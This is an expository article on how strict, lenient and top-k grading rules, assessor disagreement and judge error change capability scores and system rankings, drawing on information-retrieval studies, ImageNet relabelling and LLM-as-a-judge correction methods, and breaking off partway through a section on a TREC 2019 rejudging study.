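# Strict, lenient and top-k grading of AI answers: what crediting near misses does to capability scores

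## What strict, lenient and top-k scores count

Researchers learn what an AI system can do largely by grading its answers to questions. Its score is the share it gets right, which depends on the grading rule as well as the system. A strict rule credits only answers that fully match a reference answer. A lenient rule also credits near misses (answers that differ from the reference but some competent judges would accept), partial answers, or right answers without support. A top-k rule lets the system offer k candidates and credits the question if the grader accepts any of them. Researchers in information retrieval, the field behind search engines, have faced the same choice since the 1950s, because a search request rarely has exactly one right document.

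Take the question "What causes scurvy?", with the reference answer "vitamin C deficiency". A system returns five answers, best first:

1. A diet without fresh fruit and vegetables
2. Poor hygiene aboard ship
3. Vitamin C deficiency
4. Vitamin D deficiency
5. A bacterial infection

| Rule | What the grader does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The first answer must match | Compares answer 1 with the reference | 0 |
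| Any of five may match | Compares all five with the reference | 1 |
| An expert accepts a near miss | Reads answer 1 and finds the diet close enough | 1 |
| Partial credit | Reads answer 1 and gives half a point for a near miss | 0.5 |

On a hundred questions like this one, the same system would score 0%, 100%, 100% or 50%, depending on which row's rule is used. The second rule gives full marks because the right answer is somewhere in the list, but a user who doesn't already know it still has to pick it out. The third gives full marks for a first answer that is good enough for someone stocking a ship but probably too vague for someone marking a biochemistry exam.

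### Three choices inside one word

"Lenient" runs together three decisions: how many candidates count, how close an answer must be, and who decides.

The number of candidates is the easiest factor to isolate. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) gave language models 1,000 short Russian texts and asked which of ten basic human values, such as security or tradition, each text expressed. Each model named three values in order of preference. Across the 20 models with reliable output, the first choice matched the reference label 68.3% of the time, and one of the three choices matched it 89.2% of the time. Random guessing would also improve, from 10% to 30%, so part of such a gain comes from the extra guesses alone.

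A top-3 score doesn't measure how close a wrong first choice was to the reference label, as the same experiment shows. The ten values sit on a circle where neighbours express compatible motives. About half of the wrong first choices (50.9%) were neighbours of the reference label, roughly twice the share expected from the models' general tendency to pick certain labels. The reference label was the second or third choice in 87.5% of these near misses and in 47.2% of the other errors, so a top-3 score also credits nearly half of the errors that weren't close.

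The *Question Answering Collections* page of TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference of the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes "strict" from "lenient" scores by whether a document supports the answer, rather than by how close the answer is in meaning. In TREC's question-answering contests, a system had to return a document with each answer. If the answer was right but a reader couldn't tell that from the document, the strict score counted it as wrong, even if it was perfectly worded, and the lenient score counted it as correct.

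The score also depends on the assessor, the person or model that decides whether an answer is correct. If the reference answer for the cause of scurvy is "lack of vitamin C", a program that compares strings would reject "lack of ascorbic acid", while a chemist would accept it as the same answer. Replacing the program with the chemist raises the score without loosening the standard. Human assessors also disagree with each other. *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (Sanderson, 2010) describes Gull's 1956 comparison of two library catalogues. Two groups searched 15,000 entries for the same 98 requests, and each group judged for itself which documents were relevant. Their judgments differed considerably, partly because one group took a more liberal view of relevance.

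The reference answer itself can depend on this choice. Chetvergov and his co-workers took their reference labels from two language models that agreed with each other, then had two people label every text independently. At least one person backed the reference label on 95.0% of the texts, and both did on 61.1%.

### Scores for a list of answers

The top-k score, or top-k accuracy, is the share of questions for which the grader accepts at least one of the first k candidates. Position among those k doesn't matter, so a right answer in fifth place counts as much as one in first. Retrieval researchers call the same idea k-call.

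Reciprocal rank takes position into account. Each question scores 1 divided by the rank of the first accepted answer, or 0 if the grader accepts none, and the mean reciprocal rank is the average over all questions. TREC used this measure for its lists of up to five answers. Suppose the first accepted answer is at rank 1 for one question and rank 2 for two others, and a fourth question has no accepted answer. The reciprocal ranks are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which average 0.5. The top-1 score on the same lists is 0.25 and the top-5 score is 0.75. In the scurvy example, the reciprocal rank is 1/3 under the strict standard and 1 if the grader accepts the diet.

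Partial credit requires graded relevance, in which the assessor sorts items into several levels instead of two and each level carries a number of points. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated gain-based indicators of IR performance*, wanted such grades because TREC's yes-or-no judging accepted a document if a single sentence in it bore on the request, and so could hide the difference between sloppy and excellent systems. Their discounted cumulative gain (DCG) adds up the points down the list but shrinks those that come late, since a user is less likely to read that far. The normalised version, nDCG, divides the result by the DCG of the best possible ordering, so that 1 is perfect:

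$$\mathrm{DCG}(n)=rel(1)+\sum_{i=2}^{n}\frac{rel(i)}{\log_2 i},\qquad \mathrm{nDCG}(n)=\frac{\mathrm{DCG}(n)}{\mathrm{IDCG}(n)}$$

Here rel(i) is the number of points for the item at rank i, and IDCG is the DCG of the ideal order. If the full scurvy answer gets 2 points, the near miss 1 and the rest 0, the list scores 1, 0, 2, 0, 0, and its DCG is 1 + 2/1.585 = 2.26. The ideal order 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 has a DCG of 3, so nDCG is 0.75.

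The same list scores 0.69 under a later variant that Sanderson describes, which gives extra weight to the highest grades and uses a slightly different discount. Dividing by the ideal score also removes information about how relevant the documents are. A system that puts three partly relevant documents on top scores 1 if nothing better exists, the same as a system that found three excellent ones.

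### Agreement between assessors, and between rankings

Researchers study how much the choice of grader matters for single items and for the ranking of systems, and the two results can differ widely.

For single items, Stanford NLP's *Assessing relevance*, a page from a retrieval textbook, has a convenient example. Two assessors judge 400 documents. Both accept 300, both reject 70, and they split on the remaining 30. They agree on 370 of 400, or 0.925. Overlap, which is the number of items that both accept divided by the number that at least one accepts, is 300/330 = 0.91. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

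$$\kappa=\frac{P(A)-P(E)}{1-P(E)}$$

P(A) is the observed agreement and P(E) is the agreement expected by chance. These assessors say yes about 79% of the time, so two people answering at random at that rate would agree on 0.665 of the documents. Kappa is therefore (0.925 − 0.665)/(1 − 0.665) = 0.776. By the textbook's rule of thumb, values above 0.8 are good, values from 0.67 to 0.8 are fair, and lower values are a dubious basis for an evaluation.

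The correction matters most when acceptable items are rare. Suppose the two assessors both accept only 10 of the 400 documents, both reject 360, and split on 30, with 15 going each way. Raw agreement is still 0.925, but overlap drops to 10/40 = 0.25 and kappa to 0.36. Overlaps like this are common in retrieval. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) lists values between 0.15 and 0.49 for four experiments, including its own. Agreement can be low in language tasks too. The two people who labelled each Russian text agreed on 62.4% of them. With ten labels used roughly equally often, chance agreement is about 0.1 and kappa is 0.58, which is dubious by the rule of thumb.

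Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same systems. It takes every pair of systems and counts the pairs that stand in the same order in both rankings (C) and the pairs that swap (D). For n systems,

$$\tau=\frac{2(C-D)}{n(n-1)}$$

Ten systems make 45 pairs. If two neighbours change places, tau is (44 − 1)/45 = 0.96. If the best and the worst change places, 17 pairs swap and tau falls to 0.24. Ellen Voorhees of NIST suggested that rankings with a tau of at least 0.9 are effectively equivalent, and many researchers have adopted her threshold. For ten systems, it allows at most two swapped pairs. Sanderson objects that tau tends to be high when the systems' scores are far apart, and that it gives a swap at the bottom of the table the same weight as one at the top, where readers look.

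Two sets of grades can agree poorly on individual items and still rank systems almost identically. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026), a language model graded documents that already had reference grades. Kappa between the two sets of grades, weighted to penalise distant disagreements more than adjacent ones, ranged from 0.52 to 0.82 across collections. In the two collections where the experimenters ranked search systems under both sets of grades, tau between the rankings was still 0.90 to 0.93. Errors that affect all systems equally shift every score without changing the order.

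All of these figures depend on a judgment set, the complete record of the assessors' decisions, but nobody can judge every document in a large collection. The usual solution is pooling. TREC's organisers typically merged the top 100 documents from each participating system, had assessors judge that pool, and treated every other document as not relevant. By Sanderson's figures, this still took about 75 person-days a year for 50 requests. Suppose two systems return five documents each, with two in common, so the pool holds eight. If a third system returns a ninth, relevant document a year later, it gets no credit for it.

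This seems to do little harm when ranking old-style search systems. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) took 129 original entries from a 1999 contest, added five new ones, and scored them all with both the old judgments and an expanded set. On the main measure, tau between the two rankings was 0.9933. But an old pool should cause worry when a new system succeeds in ways its predecessors didn't, and this happened in image recognition.

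### ImageNet's five guesses

The best-known top-k score comes from an annual contest in the 2010s, in which programs sorted photographs from a large collection called ImageNet into 1,000 categories. A program could give five labels for each image, and the image counted as correct if any of them matched the reference label. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers explain that they had too many images, more than a million, to give each one more than a single reference label. A picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and a program could not know which of the two to name.

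Leniency here compensated for an incomplete answer key. It also let a program name two breeds of dog when it was unsure which was right, which the organisers' explanation doesn't mention. The organisers measured closeness separately, using a hierarchical error that penalised confusing two breeds less than mistaking a dog for a container ship. They found that top-5, top-1 and hierarchical error all ranked the contestants in the same order, and from 2012 they used top-5 alone. The human ceiling quoted for years, 94.9% according to *Eval Factsheets* (2025), is also a top-5 figure, so it is of little use for judging a program that gets one guess.

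Researchers later returned to scoring a single guess and addressed the incomplete answer key by relabelling images. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer and colleagues collected new labels for the validation images, allowing several per image. They found that progress on the old labels had become a weaker guide to progress on the new ones. Judged by the new labels, recent models had even begun to be right more often than the original labels were.

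Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, examined one strong model's errors one by one. They used about 20,000 images for which an earlier expert panel had approved multiple labels. The model scored 96.3% on these with a single guess per image, leaving 676 apparent mistakes. In 221 of them, nobody had judged the model's answer before because no earlier model had given it, which is another case of the pooling problem. Five reviewers found that in 140 of the 221 cases the answer was acceptable or the reference label was at fault. After a second round, in which they also reconsidered some of the earlier panel's decisions, 298 of the 676 no longer counted as mistakes, and accuracy rose to 97.9%.

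The abstract describes nearly half of the supposed mistakes as not mistakes at all. That is a little generous, since the 298 include cases that the panel called unclear and images with a problematic label. The panel also reviewed only answers that had counted as wrong, so the review could raise the score but not lower it. Still, the panel rated about 40% of the 378 remaining mistakes as major, meaning that a person who knew the categories would find them obviously wrong, such as calling a piece of dough a jigsaw puzzle.

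Relabelling the whole validation set avoids this one-sidedness. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators and gave them model predictions as optional hints. They judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect, found more than one valid category in 33.3% of the images, and found none in 3.8%. They then scored ten models against both the original and the new labels, leaving out the images with no valid category. Every model scored higher on the new labels, but the gains varied widely. GPT-5.4, a general language model that also processes images, rose from 72.54% to 77.64%, while EVA-02, a specialist model trained on ImageNet's own labels, rose from 91.33% to 91.38%.

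The uneven gains changed the ranking. Four of the 45 pairs among the ten models swapped order, so tau is 37/45 = 0.82, below Voorhees's threshold. All four swaps were in the middle of the table, where about two percentage points separated the models involved. The top two and bottom three models kept their places. Part of the rise comes from the rule itself, which now accepts any valid label when an image has several, and Volkov and colleagues warn against comparing the new figures with a decade of single-label results.

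### Inflated compared with what?

Whether the old ImageNet key made models look worse than they were, or the new keys make them look better than they are, depends on what the score is supposed to measure. There are at least three possible standards: the single reference answer, any answer that experts accept, and success in use, meaning that the person who asked could do what they set out to do. An expert who accepts "a diet without fresh fruit and vegetables" wrongly awards a point under the first standard, while a strict grader who rejects it wrongly withholds one under the second. Under the third, the correct grade depends on who was asking.

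Success in use is the standard most people care about and the hardest to measure. Sanderson reviews experiments on whether search scores predict it, and their results conflict. In one, 36 people each searched for information on 12 topics, sometimes with a normal web search engine and sometimes with a version that showed results only from rank 300 onwards. They found relevant items about as successfully with the degraded version, because they typed more queries. In another, people saw Google's first ten results side by side with results 21 to 30 and clearly preferred the first ten. Users notice a worse system when they can compare, and otherwise many work around it. A lenient score that seems too high when judged against the reference answer may therefore be about right for a patient user with time to check, but much too high for an automatic process that acts on the first answer.

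In retrieval research, according to Stanford NLP, swapping one assessor for another can change absolute scores considerably but generally has little effect on which system scores higher. This doesn't establish that the order also holds when a system may offer five candidates instead of one, or when near misses count, and the four swapped pairs on ImageNet are a reason for doubt. The questions to test, first in retrieval and then in the grading of language models, are how far each kind of leniency moves the score, whether it affects some systems more than others, and which of the three standards the resulting score can represent.

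## How a lenient rule changes scores, gaps and rankings

Arithmetic settles part of this before any experiment. Suppose a system answers a share p of the questions correctly by the strict standard. The grader accepts a correct answer with probability s and a wrong one with probability f, the false credit rate. Correct answers add s·p to the score and wrong answers add f·(1 − p), so the observed score q is

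$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p) = f + (s-f)\,p$$

"False" here means false by the strict standard. An expert who knowingly accepts a near miss raises f just as a careless grader does.

### Equal leniency

If a grader accepts every correct answer (s = 1) and a fifth of the wrong ones (f = 0.2), a system with a strict score of 60% gets 60 points for its correct answers and 0.2 × 40 = 8 for its wrong ones, so it scores 68%. A system with a strict score of 50% scores 60%. The weaker system gains more because it gave more wrong answers, and the gap shrinks from ten points to eight. When s and f are the same for all systems, the grader multiplies every gap by s − f, so the expected order can't change if s is larger than f.

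The smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. If the two systems' results are independent, an evaluator needs about 46% more questions to separate scores of 68% and 60% than to separate 60% and 50% with the same confidence.

If the grader also rejects some correct answers, the score can move either way. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.2, a system whose true accuracy is 50% scores 55%, while one at 80% scores 76%. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true accuracy of 67%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same formula to language models used as graders and includes the extreme case, in which a judge that accepts everything gives every system a score of 100% whatever its true accuracy.

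### Unequal leniency

If the grader accepts 10% of the first system's wrong answers and 40% of the second's, the first scores 60 + 4 = 64% and the second 50 + 20 = 70%, so the worse system ranks higher. The two would tie if the grader still accepted 10% of the first system's wrong answers but only 28% of the second's. Answering style can cause such a difference in false credit. A system that hedges and mentions several possibilities gives a lenient grader more to accept than one that commits to a single wrong name.

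Unequal strictness can do the same. If a string-matching program rejects a fifth of the first system's correct answers because of their wording, and makes no other mistakes, the first system scores 48%, below the second system's 50%. Short factual answers from language models are a good place to measure how uneven real graders are.

### Several candidates

A top-k rule raises the false credit rate even if the grader judges each candidate as before. Suppose a system offers ten wrong candidates and the grader has a 5% chance of accepting each one, independently of the others. The chance that the grader rejects all ten is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so the system earns credit about 40% of the time without a right answer.

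| Wrong candidates offered | Chance that the grader accepts at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

If the ten candidates are rewordings of one wrong answer, the grader will probably treat them alike rather than err independently on each, so the chance of false credit stays near 5%. A system that spreads its guesses therefore gets more false credit than one that repeats itself. Suppose the repetitive system has a right answer among its ten candidates on 60% of questions and the varied one on 50%. If the grader recognises every right answer, they score 62% and 70%, which reverses their order even though the grader has the same 5% error rate on both systems' wrong answers.

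### Undoing the leniency

Anyone who knows s and f can run the formula backwards:

$$p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

For the 68% above, this gives (0.68 − 0.2)/0.8 = 60%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes how to apply it to a model judge. People grade a sample of answers that the judge has also graded. The estimate of s is the share of correct answers in this calibration set that the judge accepted, and the estimate of f is the share of wrong answers that it accepted.

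Dividing by s − f magnifies errors in the observed score, especially when s and f are close. With a good judge (s = 0.9, f = 0.1), an error of two points becomes 2.5 points after correction. With a poor one (s = 0.7, f = 0.5), it becomes ten. The division also magnifies calibration errors. If the calibration set holds 50 wrong answers, the poor judge's estimated f will typically be off by about seven points, which moves the corrected score of a system whose true score is 60% by about 14 points. The correction can even produce an impossible score. For example, an observed score of 15% corrects to −6% when f = 0.2 and s = 1.

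*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) draws on epidemiologists' experience with this problem. The variance of the corrected estimate grows with 1/(s − f)², so halving s − f quadruples the variance, and the corrected figure can be further from the truth on average than the raw one. The estimated difference between two models can also have the wrong sign.

In the reversed example, an evaluator who pools the two systems' answers for calibration might estimate one shared false credit rate of 0.25. This corrects the scores of 64% and 70% to 52% and 60%, so the worse system still leads, now by eight points instead of six. A shared correction widens the gaps between scores but keeps their order, so it can't repair a ranking that unequal leniency has reversed. Using a separate rate for each system does restore the scores of 60% and 50%, but it requires a calibration sample for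 each.

### Simulated assessors

The formula treats s and f as constants, but they can vary as human assessors get tired and bored. In retrieval, one person usually judges all the documents for a search request, so a bad assessor can make all the judgments for that request unreliable. *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation* (Carterette and Soboroff, 2010) reports simulations of this problem on TREC's Million Query track, a contest with many requests and few judgments for each.

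Carterette and Soboroff began with logs of real assessors from 2009. Assessors sped up as they worked through a request and differed in how much they accepted. They were slightly more likely to accept a document after accepting the previous one (22%) than after rejecting it (18%). Carterette and Soboroff then simulated exaggerated types of assessor. The optimist strongly favors "relevant" and the pessimist "not relevant". In one setting, their average prior probabilities of judging a document relevant were about 94% and 6%. The unenthusiastic assessor rejects everything, or alternates between yes and no to relieve boredom. Others are lazy, fatigued, disgruntled with the topic, or influenced by their own last answer. The researchers replaced real judgments with simulated ones, ran 25 trials, and compared the new rankings of systems with the original.

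Carterette and Soboroff found averages robust, but assessor errors could have a large effect on the rankings. Optimistic assessors did more harm than pessimistic ones, and the researchers concluded that it is generally better to underestimate relevance than to overestimate it. As they added bad judgments to more requests, the ranking stayed acceptably close to the original until about 40% were affected.

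The formula helps explain which types of assessor do harm. An assessor who rejects everything has s = f = 0, so every system scores zero on that request. This lowers overall scores but only removes the request from the comparison. An assessor who alternates between accepting and rejecting has s = f = 0.5, which adds noise but no information.

Optimists and pessimists differ because relevant documents are rare. Suppose two systems return 100 documents each, with no overlap, and 20 of the first system's documents are relevant but only 10 of the second's. A pessimist who tosses a coin to accept or reject each relevant document, and rejects all the others, credits the systems with 10 and 5 on average. An optimist who accepts every relevant document and tosses a coin for each of the others credits them with 60 and 55 on average. The expected gap is five both times, but the pessimist tosses 30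 coins and the optimist 170, so the optimist puts the worse system ahead about 20% of the time and the pessimist about 2%.

This advice depends on the proportion of answers that are correct. On a test where systems get 90% of the questions right, a grader who rejects half of the correct answers does more harm than one who accepts half of the wrong ones.

Carterette and Soboroff also suggest judging some documents again and requiring a supermajority, such as two acceptances out of two. If the assessors err independently, this cuts a false credit rate of 0.2 to 0.04 and lowers an s of 0.9 to 0.81. The independence assumption is weak, because a near miss that fools one assessor tends to fool the others. The simulations have the same weakness, since their errors depend little on what the documents contain. Real second assessors have done less damage than the simulated errors. Parry and colleagues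 found that disagreement between real assessors did not affect the ranking of systems.

### Credit in proportion to agreement

*Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement* (Demeester, Aly and colleagues, 2015) proposes a predicted relevance model in which a document is relevant to some users and not to others, and an assessor's grade is evidence about how many. The document's score is the estimated probability that another user would accept it. The model therefore does not assume that each item has one true grade, as the idea of assessor error does.

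To estimate these probabilities, a second assessor re-judges part of the material. The credit for level i is the share of documents one assessor put at that level that the other assessor found acceptable. What counts as acceptable is a separate decision. A demanding user might accept only the top grade, while a researcher who must miss nothing might accept anything of any relevance.

Demeester and colleagues applied this to a 2013 TREC contest built on 157 real web search engines. Students had graded the results as not relevant, minimally relevant, highly relevant or top, and about 7,000 web pages had two independent grades. The table compares the resulting credits with those from a lenient rule that gives a highly relevant page (the near miss here) the same full point as a top one.

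| First assessor's grade | Full credit for near misses | Predicted credit, user wants top pages only | Predicted credit, user wants any relevant page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Highly relevant | 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Minimally relevant | 0 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| Not relevant | 0 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

In the first row, even a full match earns only about half a point, because when one student called a page top, another agreed only about half the time. A near miss earns about half as much as a full match, or roughly a quarter of a point. For the undemanding user, the two grades are almost interchangeable, so full credit for both is roughly right.

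The choice of grading rule can decide which system ranks higher. Suppose system A returns four top pages and six irrelevant ones, while system B returns two top pages, five highly relevant ones and three irrelevant ones. A leads 4 to 2 under a strict count, but B leads 7 to 4 if near misses get full credit. The predicted count for the demanding user is 2.44 for B and 2.18 for A, a lead narrow enough that a few more judgments could overturn it.

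For the real entries, which each chose three search engines per request, the model brought the highest and lowest scores closer together. An artificial system that always picked the three best engines returned 12.98 top pages per request by the strict count and 9.02 by the predicted count. One weak entry rose from 0.42 to 0.66 because it was better at finding highly relevant pages than top ones. Kendall's tau between the strict and predicted rankings was 0.93 for the demanding user and 0.89 for the undemanding one, just above and just below Voorhees's threshold of 0.9. In another task of the same contest, where 15 entries had to merge the engines' results into one list, tau for the demanding user was only 0.75. If there were no ties, about 13 of the 105 pairs of entries changed places.

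Demeester and colleagues tested whether the change makes the ranking more reliable or just different. They took Japanese and Chinese searches with two complete sets of judgments, ranked the systems once with each set, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. "Linear" credit gives a middling document half the points of a top one.

| Searches | Strict credit | Predicted credit | Linear credit |
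|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, looking for a particular site | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Japanese, looking for information | 0.84 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Chinese, looking for a particular site | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Chinese, looking for information | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.72 |

Predicted credit did at least as well as strict credit in every row, and linear credit was often even more stable. The exact values mean little, because there were only eight Japanese and 12 Chinese entries, from a handful of teams. On the Chinese searches for information, a document with a middling grade was only about 12% as likely as a top one to get the top grade from the other assessor. Linear credit gives that document half credit, about four times what disagreement alone would justify, so it also rewards systems for finding middling documents. That may be worth rewarding, but the score no longer measures how well a system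 finds top documents, and a ranking can become more stable because it now measures something easier.

To apply the model to the scurvy question, a sample of experts would read the answer "a diet without fresh fruit and vegetables". If 30% of them accept it as a full answer, it earns 0.3 of a point, compared with 1 under a lenient rule and 0 under a strict one. This credit depends on the sample used to estimate it. In the web experiment, Demeester and colleagues got higher credits when they estimated them from the better search engines alone. The credits also reflect users' views only if the assessors can judge as users would, so a panel of biochemists would produce the wrong credits if the users were ships' cooks.

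### When several grades are defensible

Experts who hold the same view can also give different grades. Each may think that "correct" and "partly correct" are both reasonable for the diet answer, but the form allows only one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It occurs when the criteria allow several valid interpretations, so a rater may find more than one rating reasonable.

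Forcing raters to choose one grade causes trouble when researchers check whether a model judge can replace people. Researchers usually ask several people to choose one rating for each item, merge the choices into a "gold" label, and count how often the judge matches it. Suppose human raters find both "correct" and "partly correct" defensible for each of 100 near misses, but mostly choose "partly correct" when forced, so that becomes the gold label for all 100. Judge X also finds both grades defensible but tends to choose "correct" when forced, and matches the label on 20 of the 100. Judge Y finds only "partly correct" defensible and matches all 100. Y scores higher on the standard check, although X shares the raters' view exactly. An evaluator who then uses Y to count the answers that could reasonably pass as correct will get zero, whereas the raters would have counted all 100.

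Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters for a response set, meaning every rating they consider reasonable, and comparing judges on those sets. They tested this on 11 real rating tasks with nine commercial language models. Judges selected by the forced-choice method performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. This worst case doesn't show how large the typical loss is, but the loss comes from the choice of judge alone.

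The same problem affects the correction for leniency, which takes s and f from human labels. Suppose the calibration set contains 100 answers that raters marked wrong when forced to choose, but they would have called 30 of them defensible as correct. A judge that accepts exactly those 30 has a false credit rate of 0.3 under the forced labels and zero under the response sets. Correcting with 0.3 estimates the strict score. If the evaluator wanted the share of answers that a reasonable expert could accept, the correction has removed credit the system deserved.

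## Documents judged again by second assessors

Carterette and Soboroff simulated bad assessors, but retrieval researchers have also compared real ones. They keep the search requests, documents and systems' results fixed, ask other people to judge the documents again, and compare the systems' scores under the two sets of judgments. Saracevic (2008), in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*, counted seven such experiments, compared with hundreds of retrieval tests.

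Lesk and Salton published an early study of second judgments in 1968. Eight people wrote 48 requests for a collection of 1,268 abstracts on library and information science. They judged the abstracts for their own requests and then for six requests that someone else had written. The person who wrote a request and the second assessor agreed only about 30% of the time. Lesk and Salton scored three search techniques with four sets of judgments: the writers', the second assessors', the documents that both judged relevant, and the documents that at least one judged relevant. The techniques came out in the same order every time, though there were only three pairs to compare. Cleverdon ran a harder test in 1970, with 19 ways of indexing papers on aerodynamics. Three experts judged the documents again, and the rank correlation between the original order of the indexing methods and each new order was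 0.92 to 0.94. Burgin also found a stable order in 1992, with an overlap of 0.49 between assessors.

### Voorhees's three sets of judgments

Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, did the same for a collection of TREC's size, using TREC-4, the 1995 contest. She first published the work in 1998. The primary assessor for each topic (TREC's word for a search request) had written the topic and judged the whole pool. Two secondary assessors, who didn't know the first verdicts, then judged up to 200 of the documents the primary assessor had accepted and a random 200 of those the primary assessor had rejected. Fourteen people shared the work, according to NIST's *Experiment 1*. Voorhees dropped one of the 49 topics because a secondary assessor found nothing relevant for it.

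With three assessors for each of 48 topics, there are 3^48 ways to pick one assessor per topic, or about 8 × 10^22 judgment sets. Voorhees sampled 100,000 of them, according to students' notes on the paper, posted as *26-Sep Voorhees. Variations in relevance judgments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness* (2013). She added three more sets: the primary assessors' judgments, the union (documents that at least one of the three assessors accepted) and the intersection (documents that all three accepted). She then ranked the systems under each set and compared the rankings.

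The assessors disagreed a lot. Overlap with the primary assessor was 0.42 for one group of secondary assessors and 0.49 for the other. On Topic 219, the primary assessor accepted 133 documents. One secondary assessor rejected 78 of them, and the other rejected all 133 and accepted a different document. Yet the mean tau between system rankings was 0.938. The 33 systems that searched the full TREC-4 collection make 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.938 means that about 16 pairs changed order.

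Absolute scores were less stable and could move in either direction. Voorhees's main measure was average precision. For each relevant document that a system returns, this measure takes the share of documents up to that point in the list that are relevant. The sum of these shares is then divided by the number of relevant documents in the judgment set. Suppose a system returns three documents, and the assessor judges only the first and third to be relevant in the whole collection. The shares are 1/1 and 2/3, so the score is 1.67/2 = 0.83. If a more lenient assessor also accepts the second document, the score rises to 1. If the extra document is instead one that the system missed, the score drops to 1.67/3 = 0.56. Lenient grading of single answers can only raise a score, but lenient judging of documents can also lower it by adding relevant documents that the system failed to return.

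One way to estimate roughly how much scores change with the assessor is to treat a secondary assessor as a search system that returns exactly the documents he or she accepts. By that assessor's judgments, the system's precision (the share of returned documents that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant documents that it returns) are both 100%. By the primary assessor's judgments, precision averages 69% and recall 57%. Cormack and Grossman calculated these averages from Voorhees's data in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*. Voorhees calls the absolute score "not meaningful" in her lecture slides, *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, and considers only comparisons within one collection valid.

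### Why the order held

Voorhees gave three reasons for the stable rankings. Averaging over many topics reduces the effect of individual assessors' quirks. Assessors disagree mostly about borderline documents, which systems tend to rank below the ones that everybody accepts. And the measures depend on where the relevant documents rank relative to the others, so changing a few verdicts may have little effect on the overall score. When one system scored high under a particular judgment set, the other systems tended to score high under it too.

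The sampling made her test somewhat easier than it looks. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) reports that the secondary assessors saw 91% of the documents that the primary assessor had accepted but only 14% of those that the primary assessor had rejected. Projecting the verdicts onto the whole pool lowers overlap from 0.42 to 0.30 for one secondary group and from 0.49 to 0.35 for the other. The paper's averages imply a kappa of about 0.44 for each group, well below the textbook's threshold for a usable evaluation.

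The same projection suggests that the primary assessor had rejected more than half of the documents a secondary assessor would have accepted. The secondary assessors never saw most of these documents, so they counted as not relevant in all 100,000 judgment sets. The experiment therefore tested the effect of a second person removing documents from the relevant list much more thoroughly than the effect of a second person adding them.

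This result has limited implications for leniency because Voorhees varied the assessor, and every assessor was trying to apply the same standard. Her union set, which contains every document that at least one assessor considered relevant, is more lenient than any single assessor, and NIST's *Consistency* reports similar results for group and single opinions. But nobody told the assessors to accept documents that they thought fell short, as a deliberately looser standard would require. Such an instruction might favour systems that find many loosely related documents over systems that find a few exact ones.

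For a second test, Voorhees used TREC-6 and judgments from a University of Waterloo team, whose members had a different background and judged documents while searching for them. The team had a middle grade for doubtful cases, which Voorhees counted as not relevant. Counting partly relevant documents differently can change scores. She also left out topics with fewer than five relevant documents. If a topic has only one, a system that ranks it second instead of first loses half its score on that topic.

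This second test probably explains a discrepancy in the literature. Parry and colleagues list an overlap of 0.36 and a tau of 0.890 for Voorhees's study, without naming the collection. Neither figure fits TREC-4. The topics they describe have titles and long explanatory paragraphs, as TREC-6's did, whereas a TREC-4 topic was a short description. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* gives the TREC-6 overlap as 0.33, close to their 0.36. If 0.890 is the TREC-6 result, using assessors from another institution changed the ranking more than using colleagues at NIST did, and tau fell just below Voorhees's threshold of 0.9.

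Rankings are also less reliable when a person has shaped a system's results. Someone who refines a search by hand applies their own view of relevance, which may differ from the assessor's. In a TREC contest on finding documents for lawsuits, where participants could appeal against relevance judgments, corrections to those judgments greatly changed the relative scores.

Saracevic recounts that in 1996 Harter dismissed the experiments by Lesk and Salton, Cleverdon and Burgin because they left out the variables associated with real users. Even if systems keep the same order when different trained assessors judge the documents, that doesn't establish that users would put them in that order. Saracevic takes the objection seriously but thinks the experiments can't be dismissed. He also tentatively concludes from the studies of agreement that experts judge more consistently and more strictly than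 people with less expertise. Replacing experts with cheaper, less expert assessors may therefore loosen the standard even if the instructions stay the same.

### The repetition with neural systems

Parry and colleagues repeated Voorhees's experiment on a collection from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning contest, which compared systems built on neural networks. Its 43 topics are queries people typed into Bing, with no explanation of what they wanted. The documents are short passages, which assessors grade on a four-level scale from non-relevant to perfectly relevant. Eight retrieval researchers rejudged the passages, two for each topic. They covered every passage originally graded above non-relevant and a sample of the rest, about 1,125 judgments per person.

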